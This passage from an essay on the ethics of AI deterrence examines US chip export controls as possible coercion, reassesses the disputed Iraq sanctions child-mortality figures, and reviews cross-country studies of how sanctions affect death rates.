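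### Refusing to sell one's own chips

A shopkeeper who declines to serve a customer normally takes nothing from him. The customer may still be harmed on the counterfactual account, because he would have been better off with the goods, but not on Immerman's, because the shopkeeper has done nothing to him. It makes little difference if the shopkeeper used to sell him the goods. *Coercion* (2026), a course handout on Harry Frankfurt's criticism of Nozick, gives the example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he is only making them a poorer offer.

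American chip controls are partly a refusal of this sort. Head Topics, a news aggregator, reports in *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed* that the United States introduced sweeping limits on the sale of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. It relaxed some of them in January 2026. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published in the Federal Register, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of export licences for Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and less advanced chips. One condition is that a product's total shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to customers in the United States.

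The United States has therefore not simply stopped selling. Head Topics also reports congressional figures showing that the administration approved nearly 900,000 advanced AI chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026.

The comparison with a shopkeeper is imperfect because the US government does not own the chips. Nvidia owns them and would like to sell more of them to China. If a town council forbids a willing baker to sell bread to one family, the family could reasonably say that the council has done something to them. But most people accept that governments may control exports with military uses, and few would say that a country wrongs another by stopping its own companies from selling fighter jets there. Advanced chips fall between these two cases because they can train medical software as well as weapons systems.

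A refusal is also more serious when the buyer has no other supplier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Joan McGregor's view that a strong party in a market can coerce a weak one that depends on it, if the strong party can influence whether the weak one suffers a great evil, such as loss of life or health. The owner of the only well in a desert is in this position. Nvidia's hold over China is weaker because China has an alternative, though a worse one. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, makes AI processors for Huawei with older machines, though only about 40 per cent of these chips are usable, compared with the usual 80 per cent.

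Under Nozick's definition, a refusal to sell is coercion only if the seller attaches a demand to it. The stated aim of the American chip controls is to keep computing power from certain users, not to make China do something. They resemble a disabling threat, because they would serve their purpose even if China became no poorer. If Washington promised to resume sales once China stopped a particular training run, the controls would become a means of pressure, and we would have to ask whether China had a right to the chips.

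### Pressing other countries not to sell

The newest American controls extend to companies in other countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that a new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts some American-owned buyers. It also requires licences for chips used in data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

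The data-centre requirement applies anywhere in the world and can cover chips already in place, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Companies already leasing significant amounts of this computing power to Chinese clients have 90 days to get a licence or drop the clients, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. Otherwise they risk fines, criminal charges or a place on a trade blacklist. Mint cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that remote access supplied 24 per cent of China's AI computing power.

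The two governments describe the rule very differently. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to stop anyone from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. (The Bureau now uses "super intelligence" for the chips and servers most people associate with ordinary AI.) It says it wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes, but not to use it in ways that threaten national security.

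In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on November 17, 2026* (2026), Guo calls the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". He accuses the United States of stretching the concept of national security to target China's high-tech industry and of interfering in normal trade between China and other countries.

Washington's case rests on the technology's American origin. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the rule's aim of stopping certain foreign actors from exploiting "advanced computing power based on U.S. technology". A car-hire company can forbid customers to lend the car to someone else, and a customer who dislikes the condition can go elsewhere. If a Malaysian company knows the conditions when it buys its chips, the United States can likewise say that it is only setting the terms of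 sale.

The argument is weaker for chips that companies bought before the condition existed. A dealer who sold you a car last year can't now decide who rides in it. A data centre that must drop a client or face prosecution is threatened with punishment, not just the loss of future chip purchases. Its Chinese client loses a service it already uses, so the client is worse off even on a historical baseline.

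David Zimmerman's work on coercive offers helps explain China's complaint. In an example retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a destitute person on an island accepts a job at a wage that barely keeps him alive. The job is better than nothing, but the employer has prevented anyone from building boats, so the worker can't leave for better conditions. Zimmerman thinks the offer is coercive if it leaves the worker worse off than he would have been without the employer's interference. An American licence to buy a limited number of H200s might be similar if the United States had also closed off China's other suppliers. The encyclopedia suggests that the coercion in such cases may lie in blocking the alternatives rather than in the offer, which would make the pressure on third countries the real problem.

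A proposed American law, the MATCH Act, would extend restrictions on chipmaking machines sold by companies in allied countries. Hindustan Times reports that allies would have eight months to comply, and that Congress will decide within weeks whether to attach the proposal to the annual defence bill. ASML, the Dutch company that makes many of these machines, got 19 per cent of its revenue from China in the first nine months of 2026. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" and "extra-jurisdictional", according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs 'comes at allies' expense'* (Chen, 2026), a Chinese state media report that draws on Reuters.

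If the Netherlands decided for its own reasons not to sell chipmaking machines to China, it would only be withholding them. An American diplomat who persuaded it with evidence about dangerous AI would have coerced nobody. But if the Dutch stop selling because they fear an American penalty, the United States has threatened the Netherlands, and China has lost a supplier that was willing to deal with it. How wrong this is depends on the penalty and on how dangerous the machines would be in Chinese hands, so third-country controls are harder to judge than bombing a data centre or declining to sell one's own products.

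### Losing first place

Technological standing is a positional good, meaning that its value to one country depends on other countries having less of it. A country can therefore lose standing while growing richer.

Losing a rank does not by itself wrong anyone. A runner who comes second because someone else trained harder has no complaint. If a competitor trips her, she can complain about being tripped, even if she was running last. Likewise, a state whose laboratories a rival has sabotaged can complain of the sabotage whatever its rank. Nor could every state have a right to lead, because at any moment the rights of every state but the leader would be violated.

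Economic rank may still matter because it can affect a country's security. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that countries with more AI chips could outcompete others economically, and a country that a rival came to dominate would lose its security. A right not to be dominated, unlike a right to lead, is one that every state could enjoy at once. That makes it the better basis for MAIM, but it also limits what MAIM can justify. If the United States sabotaged Chinese projects to stay permanently ahead, it would be seeking the kind of dominance that the deterrent is supposed to prevent.

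China could base its claim on a right to development rather than on rank. In 1986 the United Nations General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Right to Development, with the United States casting the only vote against. The declaration calls development an inalienable human right, which entitles every person and all peoples to take part in and enjoy economic, social, cultural and political development. It also gives states a duty to cooperate in removing obstacles to development. One could argue that advanced AI will soon be as necessary to development as electricity, so sabotage and export controls are obstacles that states ought to remove. The Chinese Commerce Ministry used related language about the November rule when it promised to protect China's "sovereignty, security and development interests", as quoted in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access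 to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

The reply is that a right to develop does not include a right to develop first, or as fast as possible. The country that grew at 3 per cent instead of 4 still more than doubled its income, and its people could take part in a great deal of development. The declaration is also not a binding treaty, and a general duty to cooperate does not require any particular company to sell its best chips. But the reply is much more convincing for a rich country that wants to be ahead than for a poor one that needs AI to diagnose diseases or forecast harvests. People in the poor country could complain that a deterrent had kept these tools from them, even if their country would have ranked near the bottom anyway.

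### Citizens who do not exist yet

Much of the growth that a deterrent prevents would have gone to people who do not exist yet. The philosopher Derek Parfit showed why it is hard to make claims on their behalf. Which children people have depends on which couples meet and exactly when they conceive, and a policy that changes a whole economy changes where people study and work, and so whom they meet. Suppose Mei is born in 2050 in a country where a rival's sabotage cut growth from 4 to 3 per cent a year. Without the sabotage, her parents would probably never have met and she would not have been born.

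Mei can't easily say that the sabotage made her worse off, because without it she would not exist. *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) lists this difficulty, known as the non-identity problem, as one of five serious objections to the account. A historical baseline doesn't show that Mei was harmed either, because she had no earlier income to fall below.

Some philosophers respond that a policy can be worse without being worse for anyone in particular, because the people who live under it have worse lives than the people who would otherwise have existed. Another response is that every child, whoever is born, has a claim to certain things, such as clean water and schooling. On this view, Mei would have a complaint if the sabotage left her country too poor to provide them, but not if it only left her less wealthy than another child would have been.

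The problem does not affect people who are already alive. A ten-year-old today will be 35 when the 25 years are over, and if her income follows the national average, it will be about a fifth lower than it would have been without the sabotage.

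## Did the 1990s sanctions on Iraq kill half a million children?

The best-known evidence that economic pressure can kill on a huge scale comes from Iraq. In 1996 the CBS journalist Lesley Stahl told Madeleine Albright, later the US Secretary of State, that she had heard half a million Iraqi children had died under sanctions, more than had died in Hiroshima. Stahl asked whether the price was worth it, and Albright said it was. The economist Michael Spagat (2010) retells the exchange in *Truth and death in Iraq under sanctions* and argues that the figure is very probably false. If the figure were true, a threat to a country's economy could be as deadly as a nuclear weapon, and it would be hard to defend AI deterrence by arguing that it threatens only prosperity.

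### Sanctions, bombing and rationing

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and four days later the United Nations Security Council imposed comprehensive sanctions, which cut off most of Iraq's trade. The country imported about 70 per cent of its food and paid for it with oil. The government began rationing food in September. The sanctions exempted medicine, but allowed food only in "humanitarian circumstances". The philosopher Joy Gordon explains in Public Ethics Radio's *Episode 15, Joy Gordon on Iraq Sanctions* (2010) that any member of the committee in charge could block an exemption.

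In January 1991 an American-led alliance went to war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. Six weeks of fighting and bombing badly damaged Iraq's electricity, clean water and sewage systems. Shiites in the south and Kurds in the north then rose up against the government. The army crushed the southern uprising, and in 1992 it withdrew from the Kurdish north. The sanctions stayed in force throughout the country because the Security Council now wanted Iraq to destroy its weapons of mass destruction.

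In April 1995 the Security Council created the Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil to buy food and medicine under UN supervision. Negotiations with Baghdad were slow, and the first food did not arrive until March 1997. The sanctions ended in May 2003, after the American and British invasion.

Iraq did not register births and deaths reliably in these years, so researchers estimated the under-5 mortality rate (deaths before age five per 1,000 live births) from surveys. Interviewers typically ask women aged 15 to 49 to list every child they have had, with dates of birth and death. A woman interviewed in 2006 can report a child who died in 1993, so researchers can use a later survey to check an earlier one.

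### The 1991 and 1995 surveys

The International Study Team, a group of researchers, carried out the first large survey in late August and September 1991. Its interviewers, mostly Jordanian students, worked independently of the Iraqi government. They recorded 16,076 births and 768 deaths. The team estimated that under-5 mortality had risen from 43 per 1,000 in the five years before 1991 to 128 per 1,000 in the first eight months of 1991, which meant 46,900 excess deaths.

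The increase was greatest in the Kurdish north, where the uprising had set off a mass flight to the borders. Many of the reported deaths had no date, and mothers may have left out some of the earlier ones. Dyson and Cetorelli (2017), in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*, therefore think the team probably underestimated the earlier rate and overestimated the 1991 rate. Even if both rates were right, they would be weak evidence about the effect of sanctions, because the eight months also included a war and two rebellions.

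The half-million figure dates from 1995, when the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization surveyed Baghdad with interviewers supplied by the Iraqi government. According to Spagat, under-5 mortality in the city had risen from about 41 per 1,000 before the sanctions to 198 under them (Dyson and Cetorelli give 33 and 245). Sarah Zaidi and Mary Smith Fawzi, who reported the results in *The Lancet*, estimated that 567,000 children had died by extending the Baghdad rates to all of Iraq and attributing the whole increase to sanctions. Stahl used this estimate in her question to Albright. A few months later, Osama bin Laden cited 600,000 dead children in a declaration of war against the United States, according to Pacific Standard's *The Iraq Sanctions Myth*.

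Zaidi went back to Baghdad in 1996 to check. This time each team included an international supervisor and a Jordanian interviewer as well as Iraqi staff. The teams revisited 20 of the original 64 clusters of households, where they confirmed only 9 of the deaths reported a year earlier and could not confirm 65 others. They also found 9 deaths that nobody had mentioned in 1995. The new mortality rate was 38 per 1,000, less than a fifth of the old one.

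In 1997 Zaidi interviewed 26 of the women who had apparently reported a death and then denied it. Nine said the death had happened and 13 said it hadn't. She published a partial retraction that year, suggesting that the true figure lay between those of the two surveys. She later told Spagat she guessed that some of the Iraqi interviewers had recorded deaths that never happened. Spagat points out that the families also had reasons to exaggerate, since they feared the regime and wanted the sanctions to end. The retraction got much less attention than the original figure.

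### UNICEF's survey of 1999

The half-million figure gained credibility from a much larger survey. In 1999 UNICEF, the UN children's agency, ran parallel surveys in the Kurdish north and in the south and centre of Iraq. It supervised the northern survey directly, but worked on the other with Saddam Hussein's government, which supplied the field staff.

In *Sanctions and childhood mortality in Iraq*, Ali and Shah (2000) analysed surveys of 23,105 women in the south and centre of the country and 14,035 in the north. Between 1984–89 and 1994–99, under-5 mortality rose from 56 to 131 deaths per 1,000 live births in the south and centre but fell from 80 to 72 in the north.

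The survey looked careful. The interviewers in the south and centre were junior doctors and recent medical graduates, who wrote in ballpoint and had to initial any change. An independent panel reviewed the procedures and the data and found no problems. Ali and Shah describe checks for rounded ages, forgotten births and wrongly dated births, which are errors of memory. Such checks are probably worse at detecting deaths that someone has invented consistently.

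UNICEF's executive director said that 500,000 fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s. The half-million figure therefore compares deaths under sanctions with a projection of that earlier trend. Lost progress is a real loss, like forgone economic growth, but this baseline gives a higher toll than a comparison with mortality just before the sanctions would.

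*Annual mortality rates and excess deaths of children under five in Iraq* (Ali, Blacker and Jones, 2003) calculates excess deaths against two baselines. Assuming mortality would have stayed at its 1986–90 level of about 63 per 1,000, the survey implied 382,000 excess deaths. Assuming it would have kept falling, from about 55 in 1991 to 42 in 1998, the figure was 482,000. About 100,000 of the deaths in the higher estimate therefore depend on the choice of baseline. The paper attributes the excess to the Gulf War and its aftermath, and does not estimate how much of it sanctions caused.

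The basic arithmetic is simple:

$$\text{excess deaths in a year} = \text{births} \times \frac{\text{observed rate} - \text{baseline rate}}{1000}$$

According to UN projections, Iraq averaged about 755,000 births a year from 1991 to 1998, which Ali and colleagues adjusted to about 800,000. With 750,000 births a year, every 10 deaths per 1,000 births above the baseline rate add 7,500 deaths a year, or 60,000 over eight years. Small changes in either the baseline or the observed mortality rate therefore change the estimated death toll a great deal.

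### Why researchers now think the 1999 data were rigged

After the invasion, American officials obtained a report on Iraq's 1997 census, which included a few simple questions about children who had died. It suggested lower child mortality than UNICEF had found. In 2005 a working group for the UN inquiry into Oil-for-Food used the census to estimate only 45,000 to 68,000 excess child deaths between 1991 and 1996, and raised the possibility that the Iraqi government had tampered with the 1999 data. But the census was full of errors, so this was weak evidence.

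Three large surveys provided better evidence. All of them covered the whole country and collected full birth histories after Saddam Hussein had lost power.

- The Iraq Living Conditions Survey of 2004 interviewed women in 21,000 households. Its organisers thought the first results left out so many deaths that they sent interviewers back to every household, but the rates were still surprisingly low.
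- The Multiple Indicator Cluster Survey of 2006, which UNICEF ran with Iraq's health ministry, covered 18,000 households.
- The same survey covered about 36,000 households in 2011.

All three put under-5 mortality in 1995–2000 at around 40 per 1,000. They show a slight rise between 1990 and 1991, but nothing like the sudden doubling in the 1999 data. Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that the doubling did not happen and that the Iraqi government falsified the results to get the sanctions lifted. They don't know how it was done. Officials may have altered the figures when staff entered them into computers, or pressured the interviewers.

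Mothers leaving out children who died probably doesn't explain why the later surveys differ from the 1999 survey. Women do forget or conceal some deaths, and older women seem to leave out more of them, but that would normally lower the mortality estimates for both the 1980s and the 1990s. Spagat finds that the 1999 rates differ from those in the 2004 and 2006 surveys far more for the 1990s than for the 1980s.

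Spagat also makes a regional comparison that seems harder to explain away. He uses a fourth survey, the Iraq Family Health Survey, which estimated mortality less directly. For the Kurdish north in the mid-to-late 1990s, it gives 78 deaths per 1,000, fairly close to UNICEF's 68. For the south and centre, it gives 56, against UNICEF's 130. By this comparison, UNICEF's 1999 survey was roughly right in the north, where Saddam's government had no control over it, but too high by a factor of more than two in the south and centre, where his government supplied the staff.

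Dyson and Cetorelli say the deception is "beyond doubt". They have no witness to it and no altered questionnaire, so the case for fraud rests on motive, opportunity and the pattern of the errors. That case is strong, particularly after what happened in Baghdad in 1995, but the case that the 1999 rates were far too high is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's intent.

The table applies the arithmetic to 1998, with 750,000 births. The first two rows use the national rate from the 1999 surveys. The last two use the rate of about 40 from the later surveys. Their baselines are calculated from the revised UNICEF figures that Spagat has cited, 69 for 1980 and 46 for 1990.

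| Data and baseline | Baseline rate | Observed rate | Excess deaths in 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 data, no further progress after 1986–90 | 63 | 126 | about 47,000 |
| 1999 data, earlier decline continues | 42 | 126 | about 63,000 |
| Later data, no further progress after 1990 | 46 | 40 | none |
| Later data, decline of the 1980s continues | 33 | 40 | about 5,000 |

These figures are rough and cover only one year, but the correction cuts the excess deaths for 1998 by more than nine tenths, even under UNICEF's assumption that progress would have continued.

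### What the survey's defenders say

Blacker, Ali and Jones (2007) defended the 1999 survey in *A response to criticism of our estimates of under-5 mortality in Iraq*. They argued that its data were internally coherent and agreed with an independent survey. They also argued that the UN working group's estimates were seriously flawed, and that the census data came in a format that researchers elsewhere had rejected as unreliable 30 years earlier. These criticisms of the working group were fair, but they do not rebut the findings of the 2006 and 2011 surveys.

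Dyson once agreed with them. In *On the Death Toll in Iraq since 1990* (2006), he wrote that mortality had almost certainly risen sharply in 1991 and stayed high, and he estimated 670,000 to 880,000 excess deaths by the end of 2003. He changed his mind when new survey results came in, and in *New evidence on child mortality in Iraq* (2009) he concluded that the government had probably manipulated the 1999 data. He had little to gain by abandoning his earlier estimate, which was one of the highest published.

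Other estimates fall in between. In *Morbidity and Mortality among Iraqi Children from 1990 to 1998* (1999), the public-health researcher Richard Garfield reviewed 22 field studies and found no agreement on how far mortality had risen, why, or who was responsible. His best estimate, according to The Nation's *A Hard Look at Iraq Sanctions*, was 227,000 excess deaths from 1990 to March 1998. He made it before the post-invasion surveys, when he believed that mortality had doubled.

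*The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime*, by the Geneva International Centre for Justice, a campaigning organisation, attacks Dyson and Cetorelli's article. It argues that UNICEF's staff were responsible for the method and analysis, knew the government might interfere and guarded against it. But it offers no new mortality data and does not explain why three later surveys did not find the missing deaths.

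According to Dyson and Cetorelli, UNICEF had by 2017 neither acknowledged an error nor released the 1999 data, which other researchers could have checked for signs of tampering. In 2009, though, the UN quietly raised its estimate of Iraqi life expectancy for 2000–05 from 57 years to 70.

The most interesting objection doesn't depend on rejecting the new data. Emersberger, a critic who debated Spagat online, doubts that there was no jump in mortality, but argues that even a lack of progress was a catastrophe. Saudi Arabia cut its under-5 mortality from 44 per 1,000 in 1991 to 26 in 1998, while Iraq's hardly improved. He estimates that about 100,000 fewer children would have died between 1990 and 2002 if Iraq had kept pace with Saudi Arabia. The arithmetic is plausible, since an average gap of 10 per 1,000 over 13 years comes to 97,500 deaths.

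Spagat replied that Iraq was falling behind well before the sanctions. In 1980 its rate was 69 and Saudi Arabia's was 89, but by 1990 Saudi Arabia's was lower. Emersberger answered that Iraq was at war with Iran for most of that decade, so its slow progress then is a poor guide to what it could have done in peace. Both have a point. Nobody can say how fast Iraq would have improved after 1990 if it had been at peace and free to trade, and a figure of 100,000 depends entirely on the answer.

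### Hardship with several causes

The surveys disprove the half million figure, but they do not show that living conditions under sanctions were tolerable. Ali and Shah report that income per person fell from $3,510 in 1989 to $450 in 1996. *Causes and differentials of childhood mortality in Iraq* reports that Iraq's health ministry estimated in 2003 that health funding had fallen by 90 per cent during the 1990s. Under-5 mortality in 2010–15 was still about twice that of neighbouring countries.

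To explain why such a collapse did not kill far more children, Dyson and Cetorelli suggest that rationing probably helped and that the government became better at evading the sanctions. They also claim that sanctions were only a very small part of the troubles Saddam brought on Iraq. That goes beyond their evidence, because birth histories can show when children died but not how many would have lived if the country had been able to trade.

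The effects of sanctions are hard to separate from those of the bombing and the regime's own conduct. Sarah Graham-Brown, who analysed UNICEF's results for MERIP, a Middle East research organisation, describes how the three combined. The war had wrecked water and power systems, and the UN's Sanctions Committee held up orders for parts to repair them. In August 1999 the committee had about $500 million of applications on hold. Baghdad had rejected earlier oil-for-food offers, distributed medical supplies slowly and refused to order special food for mothers and infants. Spagat quotes an Iraqi doctor who told a journalist that the health ministry had ordered staff to let donated vaccines expire and then blame the UN.

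Suppose a baby dies of diarrhoea because a bomb destroyed a pumping station, the sanctions committee delayed the spare parts and the ministry left the rehydration salts in a warehouse. If any one of these had gone differently, she might have lived. On the counterfactual account of harm, all three harmed her, so it makes little sense to say that sanctions caused a third of her death. A death toll for sanctions alone would count the children who would have lived without sanctions if everything else had stayed the same. A toll for all three causes together would be larger, and no single government would be responsible for all of it.

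In 1999 people tried to settle the question by comparing north and south. The US State Department pointed out that mortality was falling in the north, where the UN ran Oil-for-Food, and had doubled in the areas Saddam controlled, though both were under the same sanctions. UNICEF answered that the programme was too new to explain the difference. The north, with about 3.5 million of Iraq's 22 million people, had also received about two thirds of the $1.2 billion in foreign aid sent to Iraq between 1991 and 1996, roughly ten times as much per person as the rest of the country. But if the figures for the south were false, both sides were explaining a gap that barely existed, and we can learn very little from the comparison about what sanctions did.

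### What the correction does to the moral case

People still cite the figure of half a million, although the evidence for it no longer holds. The host of Public Ethics Radio repeats it in his introduction, and philosophers writing on the ethics of sanctions have continued to cite it since Dyson and Cetorelli's article. It usually appears near the beginning, to show that sanctions can do terrible harm. Whether the mistake matters depends on what the author goes on to argue.

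Some arguments depend on a death toll that large, including Stahl's comparison with Hiroshima and the claim that sanctions are as bad as war because they kill as many people. Judgements about proportionality also depend on the toll. Hardly any aim short of preventing a comparable slaughter could justify the deaths of 60,000 children a year. If the true figure was 5,000, the sanctions might still have been disproportionate, but deciding that would require a much closer look at what they achieved and whether a narrower embargo on weapons would have achieved it too.

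Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, also used the high estimate to defend the invasion. In 2010 he told the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, that under-5 mortality had fallen from 130 per 1,000 before the invasion to 40, and he credited the removal of Saddam Hussein. According to the Inquiry's chapter on *Civilian casualties*, the Foreign Office had warned that no truly reliable figures existed and that the surveys had relied on the regime's "help". An official in the prime minister's office then gave Blair the figures for Saddam's part of the country but not those for the north. In The Conversation's *How Tony Blair fumbled Iraq's child mortality statistics*, Spagat notes that four later surveys and the 1997 census all failed to confirm the higher rate. Mortality was already about 40 before the invasion, so the war did not cause the fall Blair described.

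Other arguments depend on sanctions having killed some children, but not half a million. The objection that hostage-holding puts innocent lives at risk would apply even if sanctions killed only 500. Iraq gives this objection some support, since it is hard to believe that a collapse in income and health spending killed nobody. But the best surveys do not show a lasting rise in mortality, so the support rests on a guess about how much healthier Iraqi children would have become without sanctions, which is a weaker basis than most people who cite Iraq seem to realise.

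Finally, some arguments against the sanctions do not depend on anyone having died. A government that cuts off most of a country's trade can foresee that ordinary people will go without things they need. If it also intends their hardship to put pressure on their rulers, Ramsey's complaint about using people as tools applies. A teacher in Basra whose salary no longer buys a week's food could make this complaint even if all her children grew up healthy. Gordon's criticism of the sanctions is largely of this kind. It depends on facts such as how serious the deprivation was and what the governments that imposed the sanctions intended, and corrected mortality rates do not change those facts.

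The Geneva Centre asks Dyson and Cetorelli what number of dead children would justify the sanctions. Neither their article nor Spagat's work claims that disproving the half-million figure vindicated the policy, though the question would be a good one to ask anyone who thought so. Spagat told Emersberger that the sanctions caused a lot of pain, probably helped Saddam consolidate his power and were not a good idea.

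Albright's answer is troubling even if the figure of half a million is false, because officials' willingness to continue a policy they believe has killed that many children counts against them. Walzer condemned nuclear deterrence for a similar readiness to kill. But the exchange is only weak evidence of what Albright believed, because she later regretted not challenging Stahl's premise.

The Iraqi case should also make people cautious about casualty figures from any country under economic pressure. Once foreign governments treat a population's suffering as a reason to lift sanctions, its rulers gain by exaggerating that suffering, and perhaps by adding to it. The governments that impose the sanctions have a motive to understate it. An AI deterrent that worked through a rival's economy would create the same incentives, and independent researchers might again have to wait years to count the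 dead.

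## When does economic loss cost lives?

The Iraq surveys cover one country with unusually bad data, so they can't show whether economic pressure usually kills people. Some researchers have compared death rates across many countries under sanctions, and others have studied how death rates change when a country becomes richer or poorer for any reason. The sanctions studies apply most directly to threats to cut off a rival's trade or banking. The income studies also apply to sabotage, since wrecking an AI project could slow a country's growth without blocking any imports.

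### How sanctions can kill

Sanctions usually kill indirectly. A government that sells less oil has less revenue, so it spends less on clinics and clean water. A country that earns fewer dollars can't import as much medicine, food or machinery. Aid organisations may also struggle to deliver supplies because banks and suppliers fear breaking the rules. *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot, 2025) describes these routes from sanctions to ill health. *Sanctioned to Death?* (Gutmann, Neuenkirch and Neumeier, 2019) adds less obvious ones, such as people taking dangerous jobs when they need money.

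Governments that impose sanctions usually exempt medicine, but the exemptions often fail. *The Human Consequences of Economic Sanctions* (Rodríguez, 2023) reports that 73 drugs ran short during the sanctions on Iran, even though the United States had given general permission to export 70 of them. In one case, Iran ordered $60 million of a drug that prevents rejection of transplanted livers. The order had every licence it needed, but no bank would handle the payment.

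After the Taliban took power in Afghanistan in August 2021, the United States and European governments blocked $9.6 billion of the central bank's reserves. The blocked money equalled nearly half the country's annual output and would have paid for about 18 months of imports. David Miliband, who runs the aid organisation International Rescue Committee, told the US Senate that the policy of cutting off financial flows was the proximate cause of Afghanistan's starvation crisis.

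Donors can also withhold aid on purpose. Gibson, Wise and Bendavid (2025) studied three decades of such decisions and found that aid sanctions lasting five years or more can cancel 64 per cent of a poor country's progress against maternal mortality and 26 per cent of its progress against deaths before age five (summarised in Stanford University, 2025). Like UNICEF's figure for Iraq, these figures compare what happened with the progress people expected.

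The Democratic Republic of the Congo offers unusually direct evidence that lost income can kill. An American law led companies to boycott minerals from areas where warlords made their money from the mines. Gutmann and colleagues cite a study by Parker and others which found that infant deaths in villages near the targeted mines rose by more than 140 per cent. In their review, *The impact of economic sanctions on health and health systems*, Pintor, Suhrcke and Hamelmann (2023) say the results point to the loss of mining income as the cause. Even a measure aimed at one industry in one region can therefore be deadly if poor people depend on that industry, though few families depend on an AI laboratory in the same way.

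### Death rates in 152 countries

The best-known estimate of how many people sanctions kill worldwide comes from Rodríguez and colleagues, who published it in *The Lancet Global Health*. They compared death rates in 152 countries from 1971 to 2021 with records of when the United States, the European Union or the United Nations had sanctions in force. For each age group, they estimated an equation of this form:

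$$m_{it} = \gamma S_{it} + \beta X_{it} + \eta_i + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here *m* is the natural logarithm of the mortality rate in country *i* and year *t*. *S* is 1 if the country is under sanctions and 0 if it isn't. *X* is a set of measured differences between countries, such as income, girls' schooling, democracy and war. η covers whatever stays the same about a country, such as its geography, δ covers whatever changes everywhere at once, such as a new vaccine, and ε is random variation. The researchers wanted to know γ, the difference in mortality between years with and without sanctions after allowing for the other terms.

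They found that sanctions of any kind raised under-5 mortality by 8.4 log points, or about 8.8 per cent. If 60 of every 1,000 children would otherwise have died before the age of five, about 65 would die under sanctions. The effect on people aged 60 to 80 was smaller, at 2.4 log points, or about 2.4 per cent.

The table gives the under-5 estimates for different kinds of sanctions. "Unilateral" sanctions are those the US or the EU imposed without the UN. The intervals in every row except the first are calculated from the published standard errors.

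| Type of sanctions | Rise in under-5 mortality (log points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 8.4 | 3.9 to 13.0 |
| Economic | 7.5 | 2.6 to 12.4 |
| Unilateral | 6.9 | 3.0 to 10.8 |
| UN | 0.2 | −10.8 to 11.2 |

This evidence would be weak if countries came under sanctions because they were already in crisis. If a general seized power, let the hospitals decay and jailed his opponents, and Washington responded with sanctions, mortality would rise even if the sanctions had no effect on it. Rodríguez and colleagues used four methods to address this problem.

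- **Entropy balancing** gives more weight to the countries without sanctions that most resemble those with them, so that the two groups match on measured characteristics. It can't correct for anything the researchers didn't measure.
- **Event studies** follow mortality before and after sanctions begin. Infant mortality showed no detectable rise in the three years before economic sanctions. It was 5.9 log points higher in the first three years under them, 8.3 higher in the next three and 10.0 higher after that.
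- **Granger causality tests** check which came first. Past and present sanctions went with higher mortality, but future sanctions did not, which counts against the idea that rising mortality brings on sanctions.
- **Instrumental variables** look for something that makes sanctions more likely but doesn't affect health in any other way. The researchers used votes in the UN General Assembly, since the US and Europe rarely impose sanctions on countries that vote as they do.

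The event studies seem the most persuasive of these, because a country whose health system was already collapsing would probably show some rise in mortality before sanctions began. The instrumental-variable estimates are harder to believe. They imply that economic sanctions raise under-5 mortality by 38.5 log points, or 47 per cent, about five times the main estimate. This is possibly because governments hostile to the West also tend to run their health services badly, in which case the estimates based on votes would include more than the effect of sanctions. The researchers reply that their result holds in most versions that control for trade and economic policy.

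They also note that businesses may pull out of a country before sanctions begin, which makes it harder to compare conditions before and after. Governments may also impose sanctions for different reasons now than in the 1980s, so past effects are an uncertain guide to future ones. The mortality data are another weakness, because the rates for many poor countries, as for Iraq, come from surveys, and UN agencies fill the gaps with models. Rodríguez noted in his 2023 survey that this makes Afghan infant mortality figures hard to interpret.

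The Center for Economic and Policy Research, a Washington think tank, funded the work. Weisbrot works there, and the other two held paid visiting positions there for most of the project but finished the article after those ended. Rodríguez also owns a consultancy, directs a non-profit called Oil for Venezuela and is an expert witness in litigation involving Venezuela. These ties give readers some reason to check the results carefully, and the researchers made this easier by publishing their dataset, which UNICEF had not done with its 1999 Iraqi survey.

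### Who is in the 564,258?

Rodríguez and colleagues applied their estimates to each country's population and concluded that unilateral sanctions caused 564,258 deaths a year between 2012 and 2021 (95 per cent confidence interval 367,838 to 760,677). They compared this with about 106,000 battle deaths a year, and with estimates of around half a million war deaths a year including civilians. About half of the deaths they attributed to sanctions of all kinds since 1970 were of children under five.

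Rodríguez and colleagues also report that the 564,258 deaths were 3.58 per cent of all deaths in the countries concerned. Those countries must therefore have had about

$$\frac{564{,}258}{0.0358} \approx 15.8 \text{ million}$$

deaths a year, more than a quarter of all the deaths in the world. The 564,258 deaths were also about 0.02 per cent of these countries' population. Even allowing for rounding, that implies more than two billion people. Russia, Iran, Venezuela, Syria, Cuba and North Korea, which most people would probably name first, have a little over 300 million between them.

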